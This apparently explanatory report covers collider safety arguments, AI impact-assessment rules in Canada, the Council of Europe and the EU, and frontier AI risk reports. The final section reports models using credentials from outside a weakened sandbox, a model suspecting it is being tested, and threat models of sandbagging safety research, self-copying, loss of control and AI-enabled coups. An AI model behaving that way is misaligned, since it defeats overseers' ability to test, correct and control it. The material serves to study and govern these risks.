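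Kent's main step is to multiply the chance of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is equivalent, on average, to 120 deaths. The reviewers' weakest usable bound, 1 in 100,000, is equivalent to 60,000 deaths. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and a rational public would regard the gamble as at least as bad. Kent's multiplication is the ordinary way to weigh an unlikely loss, though Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd".

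The 120 is based on a bound, the highest risk that the evidence cannot exclude, so it is not a forecast. Kent accepts that the true risk may well be zero, but he objects to people who presented the bound alone as reassuring. Dar and colleagues, for instance, wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk equaled their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be 63%.

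Kent suspects that the Brookhaven reviewers made a related mistake. If RHIC were certain to cause a catastrophe, then under the assumptions behind the weakest bound, the Moon would have been exposed to about 100,000 dangerous strangelets and would almost certainly not have survived. But if RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the Moon would have been exposed to one dangerous strangelet on average, with a 37% chance of none. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a large risk but hardly any evidence against one this small.

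Kent based his standard of acceptable risk on British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of seriously harming a small group of people below one in a million. Scaling this limit from a group of about five to the world's population lowers it to 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. He then included people not yet born. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives a century, 10¹⁷ people will live during the billion years the Earth may remain habitable, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10²² per year. Kent admits that this last step is controversial, since people who never exist are not obviously wronged. The step depends on the impersonal view that a future with people in it is better than one without.

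Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts a new risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by noting that far more die of natural causes. A stronger objection to Kent's own limits is that physics may bring benefits, perhaps including discoveries that save many lives. He grants this, but says the laboratories would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, when they had argued only that it was negligible.

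Kent also asked who is entitled to accept such a risk. In practice, Brookhaven left the judgement to physicists it had chosen for their knowledge of physics, whose tolerance for risk may differ from the public's. Kent wanted society to agree on risk limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted further research done before RHIC ran at full power. Waiting would have had some value, because physicists can study cosmic rays and stars without switching on a collider.

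### When the safety argument is wrong

No laboratory could ever demonstrate a risk of 1 in 10²², because the chance of a mistake in the demonstration would be vastly greater. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, the only number a safety report provides. P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it is.

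Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total risk is therefore about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

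If an assessment puts the risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it could in principle mean that the risk is lower, but nearly any other figure is higher.

There is some evidence on how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although such errors can kill patients. The supernova argument has around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance that the argument contains an error. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of at most 8 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese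 fisherman.

P(X|not A) is much harder to set, and the result depends heavily on it. With the other two numbers as before and a population of 6.5 billion:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 65,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 660 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 13 |

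One approach is to estimate the risk as a well-informed person would if nobody had made the safety argument. Finding a hole in a safety argument does not make the danger more likely, as Jaffe and colleagues stressed about their own bounds. The strangelet disaster would still require all four of its conditions to hold. An assessor who gave each condition one chance in ten, and treated them as independent, would arrive at 1 in 10,000. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because if physicists have misunderstood how quarks behave, several of the conditions could be true at once.

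Reviewers can also work backwards from a limit on acceptable risk. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. To stay within that limit, even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument for it, and concluded that CERN's report should not be the last word. Reviewers can use this method to work out how low they must show P(X|not A) to be, though it doesn't estimate the probability itself.

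It may be more useful to add independent arguments, so that the unknown chance of a flaw in any one of them matters less. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and in the example the total falls back to nearly one in a billion. The layered arguments in Giddings and Mangano's paper help in this way, but less than the multiplication suggests, because the same physicists wrote all of them and they rely on some of the same physics.

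Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They point out that there is no known way for dropping a pencil to end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. Colliders differ because physicists had described specific ways they might cause a catastrophe and could not rule these out by observation alone.

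### Taking a collider to court

In 2008 Walter Wagner, who wrote the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho sued in the federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. Treaties give CERN immunity in Switzerland and France, so they could not easily sue it there. They argued instead that the US government, which had helped to pay for the machine, owed an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008), on 26 September because the American share in the project was too small to bring it under the Act. She did not rule on the physics, and wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to sue.

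Winning the suit would only have delayed the American contribution while officials wrote a document. Other suits also failed, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email rejecting a request to halt the collider, without giving reasons.

Johnson, a law professor, asks what a judge could do if such a case ever reached the merits. American courts can forbid a dangerous activity before it injures anyone. In a 1946 case about a coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto a railway, an appeals court said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But when a court decides whether to grant a temporary injunction, it weighs the hardship on each side, and the end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment. The decision then depends on whether the plaintiffs have raised a serious question, and a judge without training in particle physics cannot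 tell that from the equations.

The usual tests for expert evidence don't help much. One is whether a theory can be tested, but a test that proved the plaintiffs right would cause the catastrophe they want to prevent. Another is whether most scientists in the field accept the theory, but here those scientists are defending their own field's experiment.

Cost-benefit analysis depends too heavily on guesses to settle the question. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that RHIC would cost society a net $100 million, after counting a 1 in 10 million yearly risk of extinction. Johnson raised Posner's guess at the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. Those changes turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion, though neither set of guesses is better founded than the other.

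Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and the process behind a safety claim, looking for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this is a way to estimate P(not A), the probability that the safety argument is unsound. Courts are much better suited to this than to judging the physics, because judges often have to decide whether a witness has been careless or has something to gain. But the method doesn't estimate P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, so a judge who found the safety review shoddy would know only that its conclusion deserved little trust.

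### Reviewers with a stake

In the LHC case, such a judge would have several ties to CERN to examine. All five members of the safety group came from CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, helped to judge a safety case that rested on his own paper. Giddings worked in California, but CERN had already granted him a visiting post, which he held in 2009. Dar and colleagues wrote their defence of RHIC at CERN, which was planning its own heavy-ion experiments.

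The wording also grew stronger, without any new evidence, as the papers moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the work as "excluding any possibility" of danger, and cited the survival of the Sun, which Giddings and Mangano had not relied on.

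The physicist Francesco Calogero, writing about RHIC in 2000, said many of his colleagues seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. They had some reason to be nervous, because the US Congress had cancelled a giant collider in Texas in the 1990s. John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety group, told colleagues in 2008 that the best answer to the critics was to get the Large Hadron Collider working. Running it would not have settled the matter, since a slow-growing black hole could go unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time.

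None of this makes the safety argument wrong. A catastrophe would also harm the reviewers and their families, and physicists elsewhere endorsed the result. Qualified people with no stake are also hard to find, since by CERN's own account half the world's particle physicists go there to do their research. Kent himself did part of his work with CERN's financial support.

Critics outside the laboratories' review panels found real problems, however. Kent got the claim about a comfortable margin withdrawn, and the Brookhaven reviewers thanked both him and Wagner for correspondence about short-lived strangelets, which were the gap in the supernova argument. Ord and colleagues suggest making such criticism part of the process by having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with several rounds of argument between them. Particle physicists could serve on both teams,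 provided that the second is paid and credited for finding faults. But physics can't determine how much risk is acceptable, and a laboratory that wants to run its experiment should not set that level.

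## Impact assessments required for AI systems in use

Brookhaven and CERN wrote their safety reports after outsiders raised the alarm, and each laboratory devised its own method. Public bodies that want to use AI for routine decisions increasingly fill in standard forms instead. The possible harms are far smaller than the destruction of the Earth, but a wrongly refused benefit can ruin someone's life, and a system that works adequately may stay in use for decades.

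Suppose a welfare agency wants an AI system to decide who qualifies for disability benefit, and expects to keep it for thirty years. The agency now has 400 caseworkers deciding claims. It will stop replacing those who leave, about 8% of the remaining staff each year, so 174 will remain after ten years and 33 after thirty. The agency could switch the software off in the first year and carry on much as before, but in year thirty it would have to recruit and train nearly a whole workforce, with hardly anyone left to teach it, while claimants waited for their money.

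A government willing to pay could rebuild that workforce within a few years, so this loss is easier to undo than a poisoned aquifer. But some harm to claimants is permanent. In the late 2010s an automated Australian scheme called Robodebt unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The government later repaid what it had collected, but a royal commission heard from the families of recipients who had killed themselves.

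From year 18 onwards, the system in this example will also affect future generations, because every new applicant aged 18 will have been born after the agency chose it.

### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019. It applies when a federal department uses software to make, or help to make, an administrative decision about a client, and the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives eligibility for benefits as an example. Before the system goes into use, the responsible official has to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score puts the system in one of four levels. These were the main requirements in the directive's 2023 text:

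| Level | Share of maximum score | Effects that decisions often have | Who makes the final decision | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | At least one expert | Head of the department |
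| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Unlike an American environmental impact statement, a high score leads to more than additional paperwork. Someone above the project team must approve the system and could refuse.

However, the column on effects is misleading because it describes what decisions at each level are often like but does not determine the level. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, including 55 for data and 52 for impact. The 20 impact questions cover duration and reversibility alongside rights, health, income and the environment. If duration and reversibility account for two questions of average weight, they are worth about 5 points, or 3% of the total. A system that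 scored the maximum for impact and zero elsewhere would reach 31%, which is only Level II.

An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page presented reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguish the impact levels. The current version lists them among several factors that affect the level, which more accurately describes how the level is calculated.

Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for these, its risk score falls by 15%. Suppose the welfare system scores 96 out of 169, or 57%. That puts it in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the agency's safeguards meet the 80% threshold, the score falls to about 82, or 48%, which moves the system to Level II and allows it to decide claims alone.

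Good safeguards are a reason to worry less about individual mistakes. But in this case they also let the agency do without the caseworkers it would need if it had to stop using the system. Lowering the assessed impact because of safeguards makes sense for errors that an appeal can correct, but much less for effects that build up over thirty years.

The tool's instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. They direct officials to select the option with the lowest score. Toxicologists do the reverse when they set safe doses. Officials are least likely to know about long-term effects, so the rule lowers the score where caution matters most. Giving unknown answers the highest score might encourage people to exaggerate their certainty, but a middling score with a published note that the answer is unknown would avoid both problems.

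Even with better scoring, the questionnaire would miss much of the agency's dependence on the system. Its outline refers to the reversibility and duration of "the decision", meaning a decision about a client. If the agency wrongly refuses a claim, it can usually pay the claimant later, so an official could honestly call the decision reversible. The agency's ability to reverse its own decision to automate is a separate matter, and it changes every year as caseworkers leave.

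Some requirements help indirectly. At the higher impact levels, departments need plans for continuing their work when the system is unavailable. Those plans are probably meant for outages of hours or days, but an agency that regularly practised deciding claims by hand would keep some of the skill. Departments must also review the assessment on a schedule they choose. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when a system is significantly modified. For a thirty-year system, these reviews matter more than the first assessment, provided officials ask each time what returning to manual decisions would now require.

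Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have all used the procedure to assess systems. Publication lets outsiders check the answers, which is useful because the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire. The directive requires departments to monitor outcomes and to publish how well a system meets its programme's objectives, but this differs from checking whether the effects predicted in the assessment came true. Audits of that kind found many vague forecasts in old environmental statements.

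### The Council of Europe's missing time bands

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, at first addressed the future more explicitly. It commissioned a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) set out questions for project teams to answer before building a system. The proposal, which the institute published in 2022, treated effects lasting 10 to 20 years, 20 to 60 years, or more than 60 years and across future generations as risk factors.

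The welfare system's planned life alone would put it in the 20-to-60-year band. The team's answers would then go into an automatically generated report setting out specific further steps for the team to take. The brief also called for a precautionary approach, with pre-emptive measures where a system posed high risks that nobody could mitigate.

The Council eventually adopted a method called HUDERIA. The Council's governments approved the general method in February 2025 and the detailed risk questions a year later, and both appear in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Users still consider the widest time scale on which a system could affect people, but the year bands are gone and the only guidance is three examples. A chatbot answering tenants' questions is short-term, software that predicts which pupils will fail is medium-term, and a system that sorts immigration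 and citizenship applications by risk is long-term. The welfare agency could call thirty years medium or long, and neither answer would lead to any particular step.

The adopted version is probably weaker without the bands, because an official who writes "long-term" commits to nothing. To choose a band, a named official must state whether the effects will outlast most of the people approving the system, and a later reader can hold the official to that. There is a case for dropping the bands, since any boundary between them is arbitrary and nobody can forecast what an AI system will do to society in sixty years, but an official can choose a band without a detailed forecast.

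HUDERIA does mention the future in its guidance on estimating how many people a system affects and for how long. Users should include cumulative effects on "future affected persons", which could mean people not yet born or only next year's claimants. An agency in a hurry is likely to assume the second meaning.

Reversibility is one of three components of severity in HUDERIA, along with the seriousness of the harm and its scope. Users judge how fully affected people could return to their situation before the harm, or to an equivalent one, and how much effort this would take. They should consider that some groups find it harder to recover than others. However, HUDERIA does not prescribe a score. Users may combine the components in a formula, a matrix or a written judgement, so two agencies could buy the same product and rate the reversibility of its harms differently without either making a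 mistake.

The definition also fits future people badly. A claimant who loses her benefit in year two can get it back, but someone born in year five has never lived in a country where experienced caseworkers decided difficult claims, so she has no such earlier situation to return to. Her situation is better compared with what she would have had if the agency had kept its staff.

Still, HUDERIA covers the welfare example more fully than Canada's questionnaire. Its users consider whether another approach would meet the need with less risk, and whether to build the system at all. They check whether staff rely too heavily on the system's output, which the Council of Europe warns can make human oversight "illusory". This is a danger at Canada's Levels III and IV, where a caseworker who approves 200 recommendations a day still counts as making each final decision. Users also consider what happens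 when similar systems operate together, and they plan to repeat the assessment until the system is retired.

HUDERIA has no legal force, even for countries that have joined the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and they can choose which parts to use. The Alan Turing Institute's proposal was meant to support compliance with a binding legal framework.

### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act makes an assessment compulsory, but with a much shorter list of contents. It applies to public bodies and private firms providing public services when they use most kinds of high-risk AI, and to firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Other firms can assess their systems voluntarily, for example with HUDERIA or with ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard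 that gives guidance on such assessments.

The welfare system counts as high-risk because it decides who can receive essential public benefits. Before first using it, the agency has to describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it intends to use it;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
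- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Under the second item, the agency would at least write down "thirty years", but that is only the period of use. Effects can last longer, as at the solvent plant. A refused claim might keep a family poor long after the agency has replaced the software. Article 27 doesn't require the agency to say how long effects will last or whether anyone could undo them. People not yet born could be one of the affected categories, but no item prompts an official to consider them.

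The agency must send the results of its assessment to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, but it does not need that authority's permission to start using the system. It must update the assessment if the contents go out of date. Loss of expertise might never trigger an update, because the oversight arrangements can look unchanged on paper while the people carrying them out know less each year.

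The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date applies to access to essential services.

Public authorities have more time to bring systems already in use on that date into line. Their deadline is 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then. If the welfare agency starts in November 2027, it could run the system for almost three years before it has to comply. By then about 80 of the 400 caseworkers would have left. The grace period also depends on when a product first reached the market, so an agency that buys a 2027 product in 2029 appears to benefit too if the design has not changed. For these systems,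 the assessment may come well after the commitment it is meant to inform.

The European Commission has been preparing a template for the assessment. The template could fill some of the gaps without a change in the law by including a line for how long effects may outlast the system's use, and another for the cost of returning to human decisions after five, ten and twenty years.

### The same system in every agency

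Governments rarely automate just one service. Suppose three agencies, for disability, housing and child support, each wrongly refuse 5% of eligible applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an eligible applicant to all three has a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) of being wrongly refused by all of them, or about 12 people in every 100,000.

If all three agencies buy the same product, and it makes the same mistakes about the same people, the chance rises to 1 in 20, and 5,000 people lose all three benefits. Real systems would fall between these extremes. Each agency's assessment would correctly show an error rate of 5% in either case.

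Dependence grows in the same way. An agency that loses its caseworkers can borrow some from neighbouring agencies or hire people they have trained. If every agency has stopped training caseworkers, there is nobody to borrow, and colleges may have closed their courses for caseworkers.

The existing methods deal with these effects very unevenly:

| Feature of the example | Canada's questionnaire and directive | HUDERIA | Article 27 |
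|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of use | Scheduled reviews | Time scale, without years; review until retirement | Intended period of use |
| Dependence on the system | Continuity plans at higher levels | Over-reliance on its output | No specific item |
| Lost expertise | Staff training; human decisions at Levels III and IV | Staff training; "illusory" oversight | Oversight arrangements |
| Many agencies using one product | Not among the listed topics | Similar systems operating in tandem | No specific item |
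| Applicants not yet born | Not among the listed topics | "Future affected persons" | No specific item |

Article 27 may even make the combined effect harder to see, because it allows an agency to rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. This saves work, but fifty agencies could reuse one assessment that describes the system's effects on only the first agency's clients.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites systematic reviews that found no methods in AI impact assessment for anticipating indirect, cumulative, long-horizon and intergenerational effects. Evaluations usually cover only a single task, model or place of use. Pérez-Ortiz argues for a new, "planet-centered" approach to AI and so has a reason to stress the failings of existing approaches, but the forms in Canada and the EU have the same gaps.

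An assessment with too narrow a boundary can mislead, as one of the paper's examples shows. Driverless technology cuts a car's operating emissions by an average of 21%. But it also makes travel easier, which leads people to travel more, and over its life cycle a self-driving electric car may cause about 8% more greenhouse gas emissions than an ordinary electric one. An assessment of a single car on a fixed route would miss this increase. Estimates of the extra travel range from 2% to 47%, so even an assessment of the whole system will often give a very uncertain answer.

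Agencies lack information as well as methods for assessing cumulative effects. American agencies had to consider these effects from 1978, long before there were assessment forms for AI, and the calculation for the three welfare agencies is simple. But it requires knowing which agencies use which product and whether its mistakes coincide, and no single agency has that information or a duty to collect it. In the EU, the authorities that receive the Article 27 notifications could begin by counting how many agencies have reported the same product.

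A finance or welfare ministry could go further and assess the whole move to automated eligibility decisions before individual agencies sign contracts, as the court in 1973 required one impact statement for the entire breeder reactor programme. It could then keep one region's caseworkers deciding claims by hand. That would cost money every year, but it would retain staff who could train replacements and show how often the software and an experienced human disagree.

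## Risk assessments of frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now publish long risk assessments of them, and the law increasingly requires such assessments. Unlike a welfare agency that assesses an AI system for a known job, a developer cannot know what millions of customers will do with its model, and some of the harms it has to consider would be permanent.

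### What developers test

Developers try to find out what harm a model could help someone do, whether its safeguards would prevent that, and whether the model might act against the wishes of the people running it.

AI developers usually set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, places it between the two, with some uncertainty about the higher threshold.

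The evidence is indirect because testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. For Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, teams used the model on stand-in tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the results, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But they have never rated a submission above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold but asks what score would have crossed it. Unless that score is defined, a company can keep finding that each model is only slightly better than the last.

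The risk of misuse also depends on whether safeguards are switched on. Anthropic sells the general public a version of each model, called Fable, with filters that block most biology research and some work on hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that bioweapon filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. As with the cat litter at Los Alamos, practice differed from the documented safeguard.

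To study loss of control, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This large improvement may not hold in real use. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

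Some harm occurs before a model is released, too early for a release assessment to prevent it. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the worst incidents of summer 2026, including cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, came from models that their developers were still testing.

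### One report, from threat to conclusion

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Anthropic's argument about this threat mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a more capable model, known only as Model 2, that the company does not plan to release.

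The danger is that a misaligned model working inside the company could cause a catastrophe, for instance by doing safety research slightly badly on purpose across thousands of tasks. Anthropic answers with a chain of claims:

- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide;
- the faults that Anthropic knows about should do little harm;
- a severe hidden fault running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely;
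- a severe hidden fault that shows only in certain situations should do little harm;
- safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known or situation-specific faults.

Further claims hold that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately building in a fault is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it tried to train bad behaviour into a model, a review of how it trained these particular models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It says that each of these makes a hidden fault "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make one "very unlikely". Combining them this way is legitimate if the four sources can't all be wrong for the same reason. Here they might be, because one company's staff built the models, designed the tests and interpreted the results, and the collider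 safety arguments had the same weakness.

The fifth claim treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. If a model quietly spoils some research, staff who read its logs a week later can repeat the work. But if it copies itself to a computer that nobody at the company controls, they can only learn from the logs what they have lost. Useful safeguards against irreversible acts therefore block them beforehand, as a sandbox does if the model cannot escape it.

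Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low". In February it had called the risk "very low", and it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It lists several limitations, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review by Claude. Claude's approval adds little because its own trustworthiness is in question, though a capable model may well spot errors in a long argument.

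The report covers events up to 15 July 2026, a month before publication. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so each report's conclusions have to hold only until the next one. This is sensible for a product that changes so fast, but it also means that nobody is asked to estimate how the models will have affected society in thirty or two hundred years.

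METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed parts of the report but had no power to hold back a model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the February report, saying in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

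### Who can stop a release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model poses it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with these duties, which are binding whether or not a developer signs it.

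Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also look for other systemic risks. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it would be difficult or impossible to reverse, either because the change is permanent or because repairing it would take extraordinary effort. This is close to how economists and lawyers define irreversible harm. The Code uses this criterion only to help decide which risks to assess. It does not set a stricter limit for a permanent harm than for a temporary one of the same size.

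The Code has firmer rules about uncertainty. A developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The Code's preamble endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. But the developer sets the acceptable level itself, and normally sends its report to the EU's AI Office without waiting for permission to go ahead. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and, where there is a serious risk, restrict a model or order it off the market.

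California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes a slow loss of control over the economy or the government, even a permanent one, because it would not happen in a single incident.

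New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Both states can fine a developer for not reporting or for breaking its own published rules, but neither can block a model for being dangerous.

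| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training calculations that bring a model under the rules | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Can a regulator take a model off the market for being dangerous? | Yes | No | No |

Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy. He worries that a developer could satisfy the law with one document and base its decisions on another.

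The federal position is less clear. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that in May 2026 the government's testing centre, CAISI, still relied on voluntary agreements with developers. By October the Trump administration had a new framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would turn the state laws into a federal one and add an emergency power to shut models down. However, Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would permanently override the states and leave enforcement to one official in the Commerce Department.

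### Outcomes that nobody could reverse

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone surveyed the possible long-term effects of AI in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They grouped them under science, cooperation, power, values and the ways people form beliefs. Some of the effects they discussed were good, and many could fade. Researchers usually describe four outcomes as irreversible:

- human extinction;
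- permanent loss of control, in which AI systems run what people depend on and nobody can correct them or shut them down;
- entrenched power, in which a person, company or government uses AI to hold a position from which nobody can remove it;
- entrenched values, in which AI preserves one set of rules or beliefs after people would otherwise have changed it.

Later work explains how the last three could happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years. Dictators die and their successors change course, but software can be copied exactly and checked for errors, so AI officials could go on applying the founder's instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), looks at how such a regime might begin. Anyone seizing power has always needed the help of soldiers and officials,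 who might refuse, but loyal AI could replace them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible way that people could lose influence over their governments. Governments look after citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and consent. If AI does most of the work and brings in most of the revenue, governments have less reason to look after citizens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A welfare agency that stops training caseworkers is a small example of the same process.

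A capability test measures how well one model does one task. If tests raise the estimated chance that a model can design a dangerous pathogen from 10% to 50%, and nothing else changes, the estimated risk of extinction by that route becomes five times as large. But the tests can't show whether that risk has risen from one in a billion to five in a billion or from 1% to 5%. The size of the risk also depends on whether anyone would try to make such a pathogen, whether the model's filters would stop them, how fast a vaccine would arrive and whether isolated groups would survive.

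The tests are even less informative about entrenched power. An army could use a model that passes every safety test to replace conscripts who might have refused to fire on a crowd. The tests reward obedience, which is part of the danger in this case. An assessor would have to ask who controls the model, which human checks it replaces and whether people could restore them. Those questions are more about institutions than software. Developers can test for one part of the problem, which is that somebody may have secretly trained the model to serve their own interests. Anthropic's claim about deliberately built-in faults covers this part.

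### Methods borrowed from other industries

Other industries have learned to manage rare disasters, and AI researchers have tried to copy three of their methods.

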